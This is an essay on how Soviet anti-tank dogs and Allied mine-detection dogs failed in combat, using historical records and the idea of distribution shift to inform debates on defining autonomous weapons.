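# Trained Animals That Failed in Combat and What They Imply for Autonomous Weapons

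## What counts as a semi-autonomous agent in war

A semi-autonomous agent in war is an animal or machine that a person sends out and that then chooses some of its actions without further instruction. Armies have relied on such animals since antiquity. Elephants charged infantry, pigeons carried messages, and dogs have guarded camps, hauled loads, and searched for wounded men and for buried mines. Some of these animals behaved in battle as they never had in training, and their failures bear on a current dispute about how far states may let machines choose targets.

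The Soviet anti-tank dog was one such animal. At the battle of Kursk in July 1943, each handler of the 27th Independent Mine Detector and Tank Destroyer Dog Battalion waited in a trench with his dog and covered a strip of ground 100 to 120 metres wide. When the team leader called "enemy tanks", the handler put a vest of explosives on the dog and held it on a leash. Once a tank was no more than 75 to 100 metres away, he removed the safeties and released the dog, on a superior's signal or with the words "get them". A lever on the dog's back would catch on the tank's underside and set off the charge, which also killed the dog. *The use of combat anti-tank dogs in the Red Army* (Szewczyk, 2026) takes this procedure from the battalion's chronicle. The procedure was how the unit meant to work, but the dogs did not always follow it.

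The handler chose when and in which direction to send the dog, but could decide nothing once it was running. This raises the questions of why a dog that had crawled under tanks in training would refuse to do so in battle or run somewhere else, who would answer for the deaths if it ran to the wrong vehicle or back to its own trench, and what control the handler still had. People who write rules for autonomous weapons face the same questions about machines.

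### Training, release and action out of reach

A semi-autonomous agent passes through training, release and action. In training, a person shapes its behaviour for a kind of situation without knowing the particular one it will meet. After release, the handler (or operator, for a machine) can no longer reliably direct it. The agent then senses its surroundings and chooses among several possible actions.

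Release does not always happen when the leash comes off. Paul Carell, a former Nazi press official who wrote popular histories of the war, describes a dog in September 1941 that was about to turn back under German fire. Russian soldiers shouted at it, and it headed for the German vehicles again. If the story, which Szewczyk quotes, is true, the handlers still had some control over the dog from a distance, though it was hardly reliable. A war elephant carried its driver into battle, so release came when the animal panicked and stopped obeying. Mine-detection dogs are a marginal case. They often work on a leash, but the handler cannot smell what the dog smells and has to trust it to detect explosives.

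A homing missile, which carries a sensor and steers itself, is a semi-autonomous agent in this sense if it can select one of several objects to follow. If it can only follow the object that the operator picked, it has little choice left. A laser-guided bomb is further from being an agent, because someone usually keeps a beam on the target and so directs the bomb almost until impact. An artillery shell is not an agent, because the gunner decides where to aim it, and after that gravity, wind and drag determine where it lands.

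Landmines raise a different difficulty, since they also act with no one nearby to direct them. But a simple mine is untrained, does not search, and makes one fixed response to one fixed trigger in the place where someone laid it. Jerzy Bordziłowski, who commanded the Soviet engineering troops on the Voronezh Front during the battle of Kursk, nevertheless classed the anti-tank dogs as "maneuvering mines", a term for mines that engineers lay during the fighting. The term fits the explosive charge but describes the dog poorly, because a dog can take fright and run back to the soldiers who released it.

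Soldiers do go through all three stages: they train, they go out, and they act where their officers cannot see them. But a soldier can understand what an order is for, ask about it, adapt it to an unforeseen situation or refuse it, and a court can try the soldier afterwards. None of this is true of a dog, and people disagree about whether any of it could be true of a machine.

### How trainers shape an animal's behaviour

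Trainers draw on three kinds of learning, often at once. The simplest is Pavlovian or classical conditioning, which the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov described around 1900. If a sound regularly comes just before food, a dog learns that the sound predicts food and starts to salivate at the sound alone. The dog does not have to do anything to get the food.

In operant conditioning, a trainer rewards an action and the animal repeats it more often. The trainer builds complicated behaviour in steps, first rewarding a dog for approaching a parked vehicle, then only for putting its head underneath, then only for crawling right under. Later the trainer repeats the process with the engine running.

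Avoidance training uses pain. A dog that steps on a buried, electrified object gets a shock, and after a few shocks it stops short when it notices whatever reveals the object. This behaviour can last a long time, because a dog that always stops short never learns whether the shock is still there. For the same reason, the trainer may not learn exactly what the dog is reacting to.

The Soviet method combined the first two. Trainers fed the dogs only underneath tanks or tracked tractors and sent them into action hungry. Szewczyk calls this Pavlovian conditioning, and the dogs did learn to associate the sight and noise of a tank with food. But they also had to crawl under the tank to eat, which is operant conditioning. The distinction matters in practice because a dog may still expect food at a tank but not dare to crawl under one that is firing. The habit also wore off. According to a Soviet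 document from around March 1943 on the dogs of the 3rd Guards Army, a dog stayed fit for combat for three to four weeks after sufficient training, and handlers were to release each dog under a moving vehicle at least twice a week.

In 1972 the American psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put the course of Pavlovian learning into a formula:

ΔV = αβ(λ − V)

V is how strongly the animal expects the food, given all the signals present, and λ is the strongest expectation that this amount of food can support. α is how noticeable the signal is, and β is how fast this kind of reward produces learning. ΔV is the change after one trial. Suppose αβ is 0.1, λ is 1 and the dog's expectation is 0.3. One more feeding raises it by 0.1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.07, to 0.37, and the next raises it by only 0.063. The animal learns from the difference between what it expected and what it got, so it stops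 learning once it fully expects the food.

### How engineers fit a machine to examples

A machine-learning system is a program whose behaviour comes largely from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. For example, to build a system that recognises tanks in camera images, engineers collect many images and label each one "tank" or "no tank". The model is a long calculation that turns the numbers in an image into a score between 0 and 1, using adjustable numbers called weights, of which there may be millions. At first the scores are worthless. For each image, a training program compares the score with the label and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this until the scores mostly match the labels.

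For the simplest models the correction reads:

Δw = η(y − p)x

Here w is a weight, x is the image feature it applies to, p is the model's score, y is the correct answer (1 for a tank) and η sets the size of the step. If η is 0.1, x is 1 and the model gives a tank a score of 0.3, the weight rises by 0.07, exactly as the dog's expectation did. The computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto pointed out in 1981 that Rescorla and Wagner's formula has essentially the same form as an error-correction rule that the engineers Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff had published in 1960. Large networks need more elaborate mathematics to work out how much each weight contributed to an error, but they also learn by reducing their errors.

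Reinforcement learning is the counterpart of operant conditioning. The system acts, usually in a simulator, and a program scores the result. Actions that led to high scores become more likely, and a penalty plays the role of pain in avoidance training. Engineers test the model on cases they kept out of training, then usually freeze its weights and install it.

| Step | Animal | Machine-learning system | Do they correspond? |
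|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Practice runs, at most some hundreds | Labelled images or simulated runs, often millions | Yes, except in number |
| Correction | Food, praise or pain | A computed error, reward or penalty | Yes, in form |
| Check before use | Trainers watch trial runs | Engineers score the model on cases they held back | Yes |
| Starting point | Hunger, fear, inherited reflexes, attachment to people | Random weights, or weights from earlier training | No |
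| After release | The animal goes on learning and forgetting | The weights usually stay fixed | No |

Where the columns differ, the failures are likely to differ too. Fear or hunger can keep a dog from doing what it was trained to do in combat. An image classifier has no fear of gunfire, but smoke and dust may well make its scores unreliable. Engineers can also copy one set of weights into any number of weapons, so a fault in the original will be in every copy, while dogs from the same course fail individually and in different ways.

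### Definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

No treaty yet defines autonomous weapons. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* that the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, met in November 2026 and will keep talking until 2028, but have no mandate to negotiate a treaty defining them.

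The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons broadly, as any that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention (ICRC, 2022). After a person switches the weapon on, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile, so the user does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Armies already use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

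A UN expert group has worked out similar wording. The legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) quotes its chair's version, which covers any integrated set of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator intervening. The ICRC, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), called the characterisation in the group's draft report "workable and principled". In an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the chair explains that a system is judged by what it can do, whatever its makers intended.

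The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole class, such as a model of tank. The system may find, track and rank possible targets by itself, and even time the shot, as long as the operator decides which to attack. "Fire and forget" homing missiles also count as semi-autonomous if crews use them in a way that makes the seeker likely to find only the chosen target. The directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions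 or munitions that an operator guides by hand.

These definitions may change soon. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, which argues that people routinely confuse the existing categories. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised text seems to have come out since.

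The case of the handler at Kursk can test these definitions, though neither the ICRC nor the Pentagon wrote with dogs in mind. He saw one tank coming and released one dog at it from less than 100 metres. Under the American definition, the dog resembles a fire-and-forget missile, and so a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person chose the target and the short distance made it likely that the dog would reach only that tank. If there had been three tanks in the field, the dog might have chosen among them itself, as an autonomous weapon does, because it was trained on tanks in general and not on the one its handler was looking at. On the UN chair's reading, the number of tanks would make no difference, because the dog was capable of choosing a target in either case.

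The term "semi-autonomous agent" is therefore broader here than the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous weapon". It covers the dog in both situations, the elephant that has stopped obeying its driver, the homing missile that can lock onto any one of several objects, and the fully autonomous weapon, which still depends on people to build, train and activate it.

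## The Soviet anti-tank dogs: what the records show

The Red Army tested dogs against tanks for ten years before it sent any into battle. The dogs did well in the tests, which makes their behaviour in 1941 harder to explain. Most of the people who described that behaviour had a stake in how it was seen. Soviet officers were asking for medals, German journalists were writing propaganda, and German generals were defending their reputations after losing the war. Szewczyk, who works at the Military Historical Bureau in Warsaw, has compared these accounts with one another and with Soviet archival documents, many of them previously unpublished.

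### Training and the pre-war trials

The theory behind feeding the dogs under tanks came from Vsevolod Yazykov, whose 1927 handbook applied Pavlov's work to military dogs. *Interspecies Affection and Military Aims* (Cherkaev and Tipikina, 2018) describes how Yazykov wanted trainers to stop inferring how dogs think from how people think, and to build a dog's behaviour from reflexes. Many military dogs came from private homes. Members of Osoaviakhim, a state civil-defence society, raised and trained pedigree dogs that the army could call up in a war.

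*Unknown Weapon of the Red Army* (Bezuglov, 2023) gives the fullest account of the early trials, held in 1931, 1934 and 1935. Bezuglov is a historian at the academy of the Russian General Staff and admires the programme, but the test reports he quotes are detailed. On 26 March 1935, at the Kubinka proving ground near Moscow, engineers used 26 trained dogs to test twelve devices meant to protect Soviet tanks from enemy dogs. A wire net with canvas flaps, hung around a T-26 light tank, stopped none of the dogs, whether the tank was moving or standing still. The dogs also got past a revolving shaft set with wooden rods, which was driven by another T-26.

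An electric fence of up to 10,000 volts, which its designers expected to frighten the dogs away, did not stop them. Dog and tank met at 12 to 15 km/h, so a dog was already through the wire by the time it felt the shock, and it went on to the tank. The testers also shot at the dogs, and some kept attacking after they were hit. In one trial, two flamethrower tanks fired on four dogs attacking from 100 metres. Three attacked several times, swerving around the flames, and one of them, Vesta, crawled under a tank after the fire had singed her.

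More trials followed in 1939 and 1940. An engineer named Gulik described them in a July 1941 report to the army's armoured directorate. Tank Archives, a blog of translated Soviet documents, gives the text in English in its post *Let Slip the Dogs of War* (2014). At Kubinka, a dog carrying a live charge ran under an MS-1, a small 1920s tank, which was moving in second gear. The explosion broke a track and tore off the drive wheel and the turret. In all the other trials the dogs carried dummy charges, and Gulik wrote that they dived under a moving tank "without fail". A factory had already made 3,000 of the explosive pouches.

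Gulik was recommending a weapon to his superiors a few weeks into a disastrous invasion. He did not say how many trials there were or whether anyone fired at the dogs, and he described only one live explosion. The MS-1 weighed less than six tonnes and the German Panzer III about twenty, so the damage to the MS-1 is a poor guide to what a dog could do to a Panzer III. Still, according to both his report and Bezuglov's documents, dogs from the army's central school would run under moving tanks before the war.

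The dog carried the charge in two pouches, one on each side. A German army manual of January 1942, based on captured equipment, describes two charges of 6 kilograms each and a wooden lever about 20 centimetres long that leaned up and back from the dog's shoulders. When the lever caught on a vehicle's hull, it pulled out a pin and released a striker that hit the detonator. Other sources give lighter loads, and a note on Gulik's diagram gives the weight of the whole device as about 4.5 kilograms, so there was probably more than one model. Pressure from any object could trigger the lever, so once the handler had taken off the safeties, the dog was also a danger to Soviet soldiers in the trenches.

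Popular histories usually blame the failures of 1941 on training with parked, silent tanks, which saved fuel and ammunition. This cannot be true of the dogs at Kubinka, but it may be true of many that went to the front. A full course took five to six months, according to Bezuglov. Szewczyk writes that the army formed its first battalion, with 212 dogs, in June 1941 and began forming eight more units around the end of July. These grew into larger units with 504 dogs each on paper, or about 4,000 in all. German troops met mine-dogs in numbers from late September, and by then a dog that had started its course after the invasion had trained for three months at most. The dogs at the front may therefore have differed from those in the trials as much as the battlefield differed from the proving ground. This makes it harder to treat the case as a pure example of distribution shift, a difference between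 the conditions of training and those of use.

### The first battles and Vinogradsky's report

Russian websites date the first success to 27 July 1941, when a mongrel called Irma is supposed to have blown up a tank at Rogachevo. Szewczyk found no document that supports the story. The earliest German account, by Hans von Luck, then a captain in the 7th Panzer Division, describes an incident in late July or early August. In an abandoned village, a dog ran up to his men, wagging its tail. When they tried to stroke it, it crawled under an armoured vehicle and exploded. The vehicle, probably a scout car or a troop carrier, was damaged but did not burn.

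On 30 September the 3rd Panzer Division met the dogs in a village called Savarkov. According to Carell, Russian soldiers there shouted at a dog to make it turn round. The division's veterans said instead that the dogs ran straight for the German troop carriers, ignoring the machine guns, and that the Germans shot all seven. Two days later, according to Carell, two dogs ran out of a maize field at Karachev towards tanks of the 18th Panzer Division that had just stopped and switched off their engines. One got under the leading tank and blew up. Nobody knows whether the tank was ever repaired. But the historian David Stahel, who used the division's war diary, dates its first encounter with the dogs to 5 October at the earliest.

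The army kept sending dogs forward. Tank Archives' *Tank Dogs in Combat* (2014) translates an order of 14 October that sent companies of them to Mozhaisk, Volokolamsk and two other places on the approaches to Moscow. The blogger doubts that they fought there, because the Germans already held much of the area. But Mozhaisk did not fall until 18 October and Volokolamsk held out until the 27th, so some of the dogs may have arrived in time.

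Captain Vinogradsky's report, the most damaging document about the dogs, bears the date 16 October 1941. He described what happened to one unit, in four points:

- Most of the dogs refused to work. They came back as soon as their handlers released them and tried to jump into the trenches, which endangered the infantry. There were six "unfortunate accidents".
- Nine dogs ran erratically about the field. The artillery and mortar fire frightened them, and they looked for cover in shell craters and gullies. Explosions killed three, and two disappeared. Rifle and machine-gun fire killed the rest as they tried to get back to the Soviet lines.
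- The Germans shot three dogs and carried them away, and nobody tried to recover them.
- Four dogs probably exploded near German tanks, but there was no proof that they destroyed any.

Historians cannot check any of this against the original report because Yuri Veremeyev, the Ukrainian historian who found the handwritten document in an archive, put only selected fragments on his website and gave no file reference. Later books and Szewczyk rely on those fragments. Popular accounts usually put the group at thirty dogs, but Vinogradsky's four points account for only 22 (6 + 9 + 3 + 4), even if every accident involved a different dog. The other eight may have come back without exploding, they may appear in a passage that Veremeyev left out, or the figure of thirty may be wrong. Many retellings also turn the six accidents into six dogs that blew up in the trenches and killed soldiers, though the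 fragment contains no casualty figures.

If the report is genuine, more dogs caused accidents among their own troops than exploded anywhere near the enemy. A German article makes the general picture more credible. Fritz Lucke, a war correspondent, wrote in a Berlin newspaper on 1 November 1941 that a group of dogs had run towards German vehicles east of Bryansk, turned back a few yards short, then approached again, wagging their tails, until the soldiers shot them. Their handlers had not pulled the pins. Soviet prisoners told the Germans that most of the dogs were badly trained, that very few would crawl under a moving tank, and that many had run away even from firecrackers. Lucke was writing propaganda, and prisoners tend to say what their captors want to hear. But he and Vinogradsky describe the same behaviour from opposite sides of the front, and Lucke can hardly have seen an internal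 Soviet report.

The German army still took the threat seriously. It warned its units, and soldiers began to shoot every dog they saw. In late November, a radio operator, probably in the 7th Panzer Division, counted 42 dead mine-dogs in the snow and heard of none in his sector that had reached its target.

### Whether the dogs were looking for the smell of diesel

There is little evidence for the best-known story about the Soviet anti-tank dogs, which is that they blew up Soviet tanks because of the smell. According to the story, Soviet trainers used their own tanks, which burned diesel, while German tanks burned petrol, so in battle the dogs ran to the fuel they knew. If true, this would be a clear example of a proxy cue, a feature that went along with the target in training and that the animal learned to follow instead.

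The MS-1 that the dog destroyed at Kubinka had a petrol engine. Tank Archives treats this as a refutation of the claim that the dogs were trained on diesel tanks, and adds that using the new diesel T-34 and KV for training would have been wasteful. The four types of tank in the trials of March 1935 also ran on petrol. The army's 1942 instruction, translated in Tank Archives' *Anti-Tank Dog Instructions* (2022), required each infantry division to give its dog company one working tank for training, "preferably a captured one". Commanders who followed that advice would have fed their dogs under German tanks.

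This evidence does not establish which vehicles the dogs of 1941 were fed under every day. The tanks used in trials may not have been the ones used in daily training, and the advice about captured tanks came after the first failures. It may have been a response to them, although Soviet divisions could also spare captured tanks more easily than their own. Trainers also used tracked tractors, and one of the most common, the Stalinets S-65, had a diesel engine. Some dogs may therefore have learned to associate the smell of diesel with food without ever seeing a T-34.

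Even so, the smell of fuel would have been a poor way to tell the two sides apart. The T-34 and the KV were a minority of Soviet tanks in June 1941. Most of the rest were T-26s and BTs, nearly all with petrol engines. A dog looking for diesel would have ignored most Soviet tanks, and a dog looking for petrol might have run to a T-26 as readily as to a Panzer III. The blogger's argument has the same weakness as the story he attacks, because he assumes that dogs trained on old petrol tanks would not meet that smell on their own side, when in 1941 they quite likely would have.

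The few attacks that German witnesses described are also evidence against the dogs strongly preferring diesel. Von Luck's dog crawled under a German vehicle, and the dog at Karachev dived under a German tank. Both vehicles almost certainly ran on petrol. Vinogradsky's dogs went back to the trenches, where there was no tank to smell.

General Erhard Raus, who commanded German armoured troops near Moscow in October 1941, gave a different reason for Soviet losses. He wrote in his memoirs that on several occasions dogs had fled from the fire of German tanks and sought shelter underneath Russian ones, "which promptly blew up". On this account, the dogs ran to the nearest cover they knew, a tank that was not shooting at them. This would fit with Vinogradsky's dogs, which hid in craters and gullies. But Raus was repeating others' reports and named no unit, place or date. He had also seen no evidence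 that a dog ever destroyed a German tank, although, if Carell is right, a tank at Karachev was hit in those same weeks.

Soviet commanders did worry that the dogs would run under Soviet tanks. The 1942 instruction permitted dogs in an attack only where no Soviet tanks were accompanying the infantry or fighting in the same direction, and the army repeated the restriction the following year. Dogs that had learned to run under any tank would explain the rule more simply than dogs that preferred diesel, because nothing in the feeding method taught a dog to tell a German tank from a Soviet one.

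Smell may have drawn some dogs to Soviet tanks. To show this, a historian would need a record of the vehicles in the training schools in 1941 or a Soviet report of a tank lost to the army's own dogs. Szewczyk and Tank Archives cite neither, and they don't mention any test in which dogs had to choose between a diesel tank and a petrol one.

### How many tanks the dogs destroyed

Russian publications still credit the dogs with more than 300 German tanks, about as many as two armoured divisions had. The Soviet total for the whole war is 304, but the figures behind it are inconsistent. Official Russian accounts, which Szewczyk collects, list 192 vehicles destroyed or damaged in 1941 and 1942 and another 48 tanks in 1943. These add up to 240, but the same accounts give only 230 for the longer period from 1941 to May 1944.

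If the figure of 230 is right, the dogs must have destroyed 74 more tanks in the last year of the war, when hardly any anti-tank dogs were left in service. Szewczyk found documents for three hits in that year, one of them on a vehicle that may have been a half-tracked truck. Bezuglov writes that dogs destroyed more than 300 tanks in the defensive battles of 1941 and 1942 alone. His source is a book by Vladimir Shvabsky, a historian of military dogs, whose website also gives the often repeated average of thirteen dogs for each tank. Some of the documents Shvabsky published are in a museum collection that Szewczyk could not access.

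At least one of Shvabsky's stories seems to be copied from an earlier report. On 8 May 1943, Popov and Duchnik, two privates of the 2nd Independent Regiment of Special Service Dog Trainers, reported that their dogs had blown up two medium tanks at Privolnoye in Ukraine. In Shvabsky's account, two soldiers of the same regiment with slightly different names destroy two medium tanks on 8 May 1945 at a Privolnoye in Czechoslovakia. Szewczyk could not find a village of that name in Czechoslovakia.

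The individual claims come mostly from applications for medals and from units that described their own achievements. The largest are these:

| Place and date | Soviet claim for the dogs | German accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Near Kharkov, 17 May 1942 | 8 tanks and 1 armoured vehicle, by one platoon | Carell describes packs of dogs and some explosions, but no particular losses |
| Rostov, 22 July 1942 | 24 tanks | The history of an SS tank battalion lists mine-dogs among the defences, but no losses to them |
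| Stalingrad, August and September 1942 | 30 tanks destroyed or damaged, by one unit with all its weapons | The 24th Panzer Division captured 4 mine-dogs on 28 September |
| Kursk, July 1943 | 12 or 15 tanks | The 11th Panzer Division knew from prisoners about a mine-dog battalion, but recorded no losses to it |

The Kharkov claim rests on an application for the Order of the Red Banner for Sergeant Major Aleksei Zubko. According to the application, he let the tanks come within 20 to 40 metres before releasing his dogs, and destroyed seven this way and an eighth during the retreat. The application lists his losses as three men. In an attached statement, the commander of the rifle regiment he was supporting put them at eight men, four of them missing, and fifteen dogs. Both documents were written to help Zubko get the medal, and neither writer could have gone back to inspect the tanks during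 a retreat.

It is easier to see how the tank counts grew at Stalingrad. The 28th Independent Dog Tank Destroyer Group had 202 men and 202 dogs. On 1 October 1942, the division it served with asked General Chuikov, the commander of the 62nd Army, for a letter of thanks to the group. The request, which appears in Tank Archives' *Anti-Tank Dogs at Stalingrad* (2023), credits the group with 30 tanks, including 13 by Sergeant Kryukov and 19 others on 13 September. All 20 men died, so someone else must have counted the tanks, during a battle and under air attack. Later Soviet figures for the group rise to 42, which may include fighting after 1 October.

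Under the 1942 instruction, each handler also carried an automatic rifle, an anti-tank grenade and two bottles of incendiary liquid, and was to keep fighting with them after releasing his dog. At Stalingrad the unit also had squads with anti-tank rifles. An award application for Private Ivan Losev credits one tank to his dog and the next to a bundle of grenades. An officer adding up the day's results would have counted both tanks for the dog unit. Szewczyk found that armoured troop carriers and scout cars were also reported as tanks. The instruction required company commanders to record each successful use of the dogs and report it to their superiors, but its list of their duties does not include recording failures.

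The best-documented use of the dogs was at Kursk, recorded in the chronicle of the 27th Battalion. Three platoons, with 52 dogs in all (23, 14 and 15), supported three regiments. The chronicle lists 12 tanks destroyed by the dogs and 3 by the platoons' anti-tank rifles. General Bordziłowski's book on military engineers attributes 15 tanks to the dogs and says 6 more were damaged with the rifles. His figure of 15 may be the sum of the chronicle's 12 and 3, but this is only a guess.

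Even the lower figure of twelve tanks looks high. The platoon with 23 dogs stood on the front edge of the defence near a hill, and the German tanks went round it through the valleys on both sides, so those dogs had little chance to attack. The other two platoons had 29 dogs between them. According to Bordziłowski, the handlers usually sent two or three dogs at each tank. At that rate, twelve tanks would have taken 24 to 36 dogs, so almost every attempt would have had to succeed, even though heavy machine-gun fire killed some of the dogs on the way. Fifteen tanks would have taken at least 30 dogs, more than the two platoons had.

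The battalion's chronicler acknowledged that nobody could examine the damage, because the wrecks lay on German-held ground and many of the handlers had died, some of them burned by flamethrower tanks.

The lack of German reports is not conclusive either. A crew whose tank blew up from below in battle would naturally have blamed a mine. The Germans did not count a tank as lost if mechanics repaired its broken track overnight, though a Soviet observer would have called it destroyed. Szewczyk wants historians to compare the claims with the German registers of lost vehicles, which nobody seems to have done systematically. For now, the German accounts make it likely that dogs hit at least a few vehicles. The figure of 304 has no reliable basis, and the real number is probably much lower.

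German newspapers exaggerated the dogs' failures. On 6 June 1942 a German-controlled paper in occupied Poland printed the story of a captured Soviet sergeant named Vladimirovich. According to the story, the Red Army had planned to send 800 dogs through a narrow gap at Kharkov. When the Germans opened fire, the dogs turned round and jumped on the Soviet soldiers, and the charges went off one after another in the middle of the unit. A second paper carried the same text under the same headline. Eight hundred dogs would have been more than one and a half full units in one place, and no Soviet document that Szewczyk found mentions such a disaster. In the same weeks, an exhibition in Berlin called "The Soviet Paradise" displayed a stuffed dog with a saddle and lever.

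The story may contain some truth. Both sides agree that the Red Army used dogs near Kharkov in the middle of May, and seven months earlier Vinogradsky had described dogs returning to the trenches. But a propagandist who knew that mine-dogs sometimes ran back could have invented the rest. TIME's *World War* repeated a larger claim from the wartime German press, that 27,000 demolition dogs were in kennels near Pavlograd, that 100,000 had been trained in all, and that they had not destroyed one tank. The Red Army used about 60,000 to 68,000 dogs in the whole war, for every purpose from guarding camps to pulling sledges.

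### The rules of 1942 and 1943

The army's instructions are more useful than its victory claims, because officers wrote them for people who had to make the dogs work. The 1942 instruction, as translated by Tank Archives, set limits on how units could use the dogs. Handlers could release a dog up to 200 metres from a tank, but the dogs were effective at 100 to 150. Commanders had to pull the dogs out of the front line every ten days for more training in the rear. Where the snow was deeper than 30 centimetres, commanders could use dogs only on roads or where the wind had cleared the ground.

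Around March 1943, officers of the 3rd Guards Army recorded what they had since learned. They cut the release distance to between 50 and 100 metres and made the dogs' routine stricter. The dogs practised twice a week, because the skill otherwise faded in three to four weeks, and were normally to spend no more than 24 hours in an open combat position. Handlers fed them twice a day, the last time at least two to three hours before they took up position, which suggests that by then the dogs went into battle hungry but not starving. The officers banned the dogs from joint operations with Soviet tanks because they considered them a danger to the tanks. A commander who ignored the ban could not have claimed that he had not been warned, which bears on whether he should answer for what a dog then did.

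The officers also listed what had gone wrong. Some commanders had given the dog units no clear task or had used the handlers as ordinary riflemen. Others had split the platoons up among the battalions. Units had neglected regular practice, and the dogs had lost their habits. Some commanders had even expected dogs to destroy tanks 300 to 1,500 metres away. The officers blamed every failure on the people in charge rather than the method, and concluded that the dogs were a foolproof weapon if used correctly. The dogs were not foolproof, though, because they worked only at 50 to 100 metres, for a few weeks after training, and with no friendly tanks nearby.

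Handlers did not always keep to these distances. At Privolnoye in May 1943, Popov released his dog at 80 to 100 metres and Duchnik at 100 to 150. In Latvia in December 1944, a private named Magalyas fired until he ran out of ammunition, then let a German vehicle come within about 30 metres before sending his dog. A short run gave the dog less time to panic and the enemy less time to shoot it, but left the handler very close to a tank.

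By then the army had largely given up the method. It had more anti-tank guns, and it needed dogs to find mines. In June 1943 it combined anti-tank and mine-detection dog companies in the same battalions, and in October it began dissolving the anti-tank companies and retraining their dogs and handlers for mine detection. Some of the retrained dogs reportedly kept their anti-tank behaviour until the end of the war. This is hard to reconcile with the skill fading in three to four weeks, unless the dogs lost their readiness to crawl under a moving tank but still expected to find food there.

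## Distribution shift: when combat differs from training

In 1943, while the Red Army was moving its dogs from attacking tanks to detecting mines, Britain and the United States were also training mine-detection dogs. The best wartime figures on distribution shift come from mine dogs, because testers knew how many mines they had buried, whereas nobody could reliably count the tanks that anti-tank dogs had destroyed.

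### Expected error in training and in the field

Write f for the trained agent, which turns whatever it senses, x, into a response, f(x). The correct response is y. For a mine dog, x is everything that reaches its nose, eyes and ears at one spot, f(x) is whether it sits down there, and y is whether the spot holds a mine. The loss L is 0 if the response is right and 1 if it is wrong. P is the training distribution, which is how often each combination of x and y occurs on the training ground. The expected error is the average loss over many spots drawn from P:

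e_P(f) = E_P[L(f(x), y)]

The field has its own distribution, Q, and so its own expected error:

e_Q(f) = E_Q[L(f(x), y)]

A shift occurs if Q differs from P, and it does harm if e_Q(f) is larger than e_P(f). A shift may also do no harm. For example, a dog that learned its job in deep snow would probably do better on dry grass.

Both lines use the same f, which assumes that the agent does not change between the test and the battle. If it does change, we cannot attribute a rise in errors entirely to the shift. The anti-tank dogs lost their habits after three or four weeks without practice, so a dog that failed after a month in the trenches might by then have failed at Kubinka too. An image classifier with frozen weights stays the same, so it is easier to isolate the effect of the shift on a classifier than on a dog.

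*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the usual names for shifts, based on which part of the distribution changes. In a covariate shift, the mix of conditions, p(x), changes, but any given x still means what it did before. For example, more of the mines are old, or snow covers the ground.

A concept shift is a change in p(y|x), here the probability of a mine given what the dog senses. Loose earth on a training ground usually means a buried mine, but on a battlefield it more often means that a shell landed.

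In a label shift, the targets become more or less common, so p(y) changes, but mines and empty ground each smell as they did before. Suppose a dog sits to alert at 90% of mines and 5% of empty spots (these rates are invented). If half the spots on the training ground hold mines, about 95% of its alerts are right. If only one spot in a hundred holds a mine, then 10,000 spots produce 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones, so only 15% of the alerts are right. The dog is no worse at telling a mine from bare earth, but its handler now investigates six or seven places for every mine he finds. All three changes may well occur together on a real battlefield.

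### The same dog on two minefields

A change in the mix can halve a dog's results without any change in the dog. The rates in this example are invented. Suppose a dog finds 95% of fresh mines and 40% of old ones. On a training field where 90% of the mines are fresh, it finds

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%

On a battlefield where only 20% of them are fresh, it finds

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 40% = 51%

The dog still finds fresh mines well and old ones poorly, at the same rates as before. If the trainers had reported the two rates separately, an officer who knew roughly how old the enemy's mines were could have worked out the 51% in advance. He could have learned almost nothing about his own minefield from the single figure of 89.5%.

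The sum needs a rate for every condition that occurs in the field. If the enemy also lays mines in flooded potholes and nobody has tested the dog on those, that rate is unknown. American handlers in Vietnam had this problem with a dog called Abby. Evans's *A Brief History of Mine Detection Dogs* quotes the record of her trail search on 3 June 1971. She alerted to an artillery shell on a tripwire, a buried mortar round and a hidden 500-pound bomb, but walked past a 35-pound anti-tank mine in a mud puddle.

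### American mine dogs in 1943 and 1944

The American army wanted mine dogs because its detectors could not find the nonmetallic mines that the enemy had begun to lay in North Africa. *Dogs and National Defense* (Waller, 1958), a study for the army's Quartermaster General, is the standard account. The trainers used avoidance training with a light electric shock. A dog that noticed a buried object was supposed to sit down one to four paces short of it.

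Testers in the United States rated the mine-detection dogs excellent. But in two tests overseas in September 1944, the dogs found only 51% and 48% of the mines. The army's engineers considered a method practical only if it found at least 90%, so the army disbanded both of its mine-dog units and stopped the training.

The tests at home may have been less impressive than that verdict suggests. At a demonstration at Fort Belvoir in Virginia, the dogs missed 20% of the mines and gave false alerts at another 20% of the spots. Dog Law Reporter's *Why Did Mine Dogs Work for the Brits* (2011), a blog post that summarises Michael Lemish's history *War Dogs*, adds that the test area was about 12 feet square and the mines lay 18 inches apart. A dog that sat down almost anywhere in that square would have been within the permitted four paces, roughly 10 feet, of a mine. The officers who watched were still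 greatly impressed. If 80% was typical of the dogs at home, they never met the engineers' standard, and their performance fell from 80%, not near perfection, to about 50% in the field.

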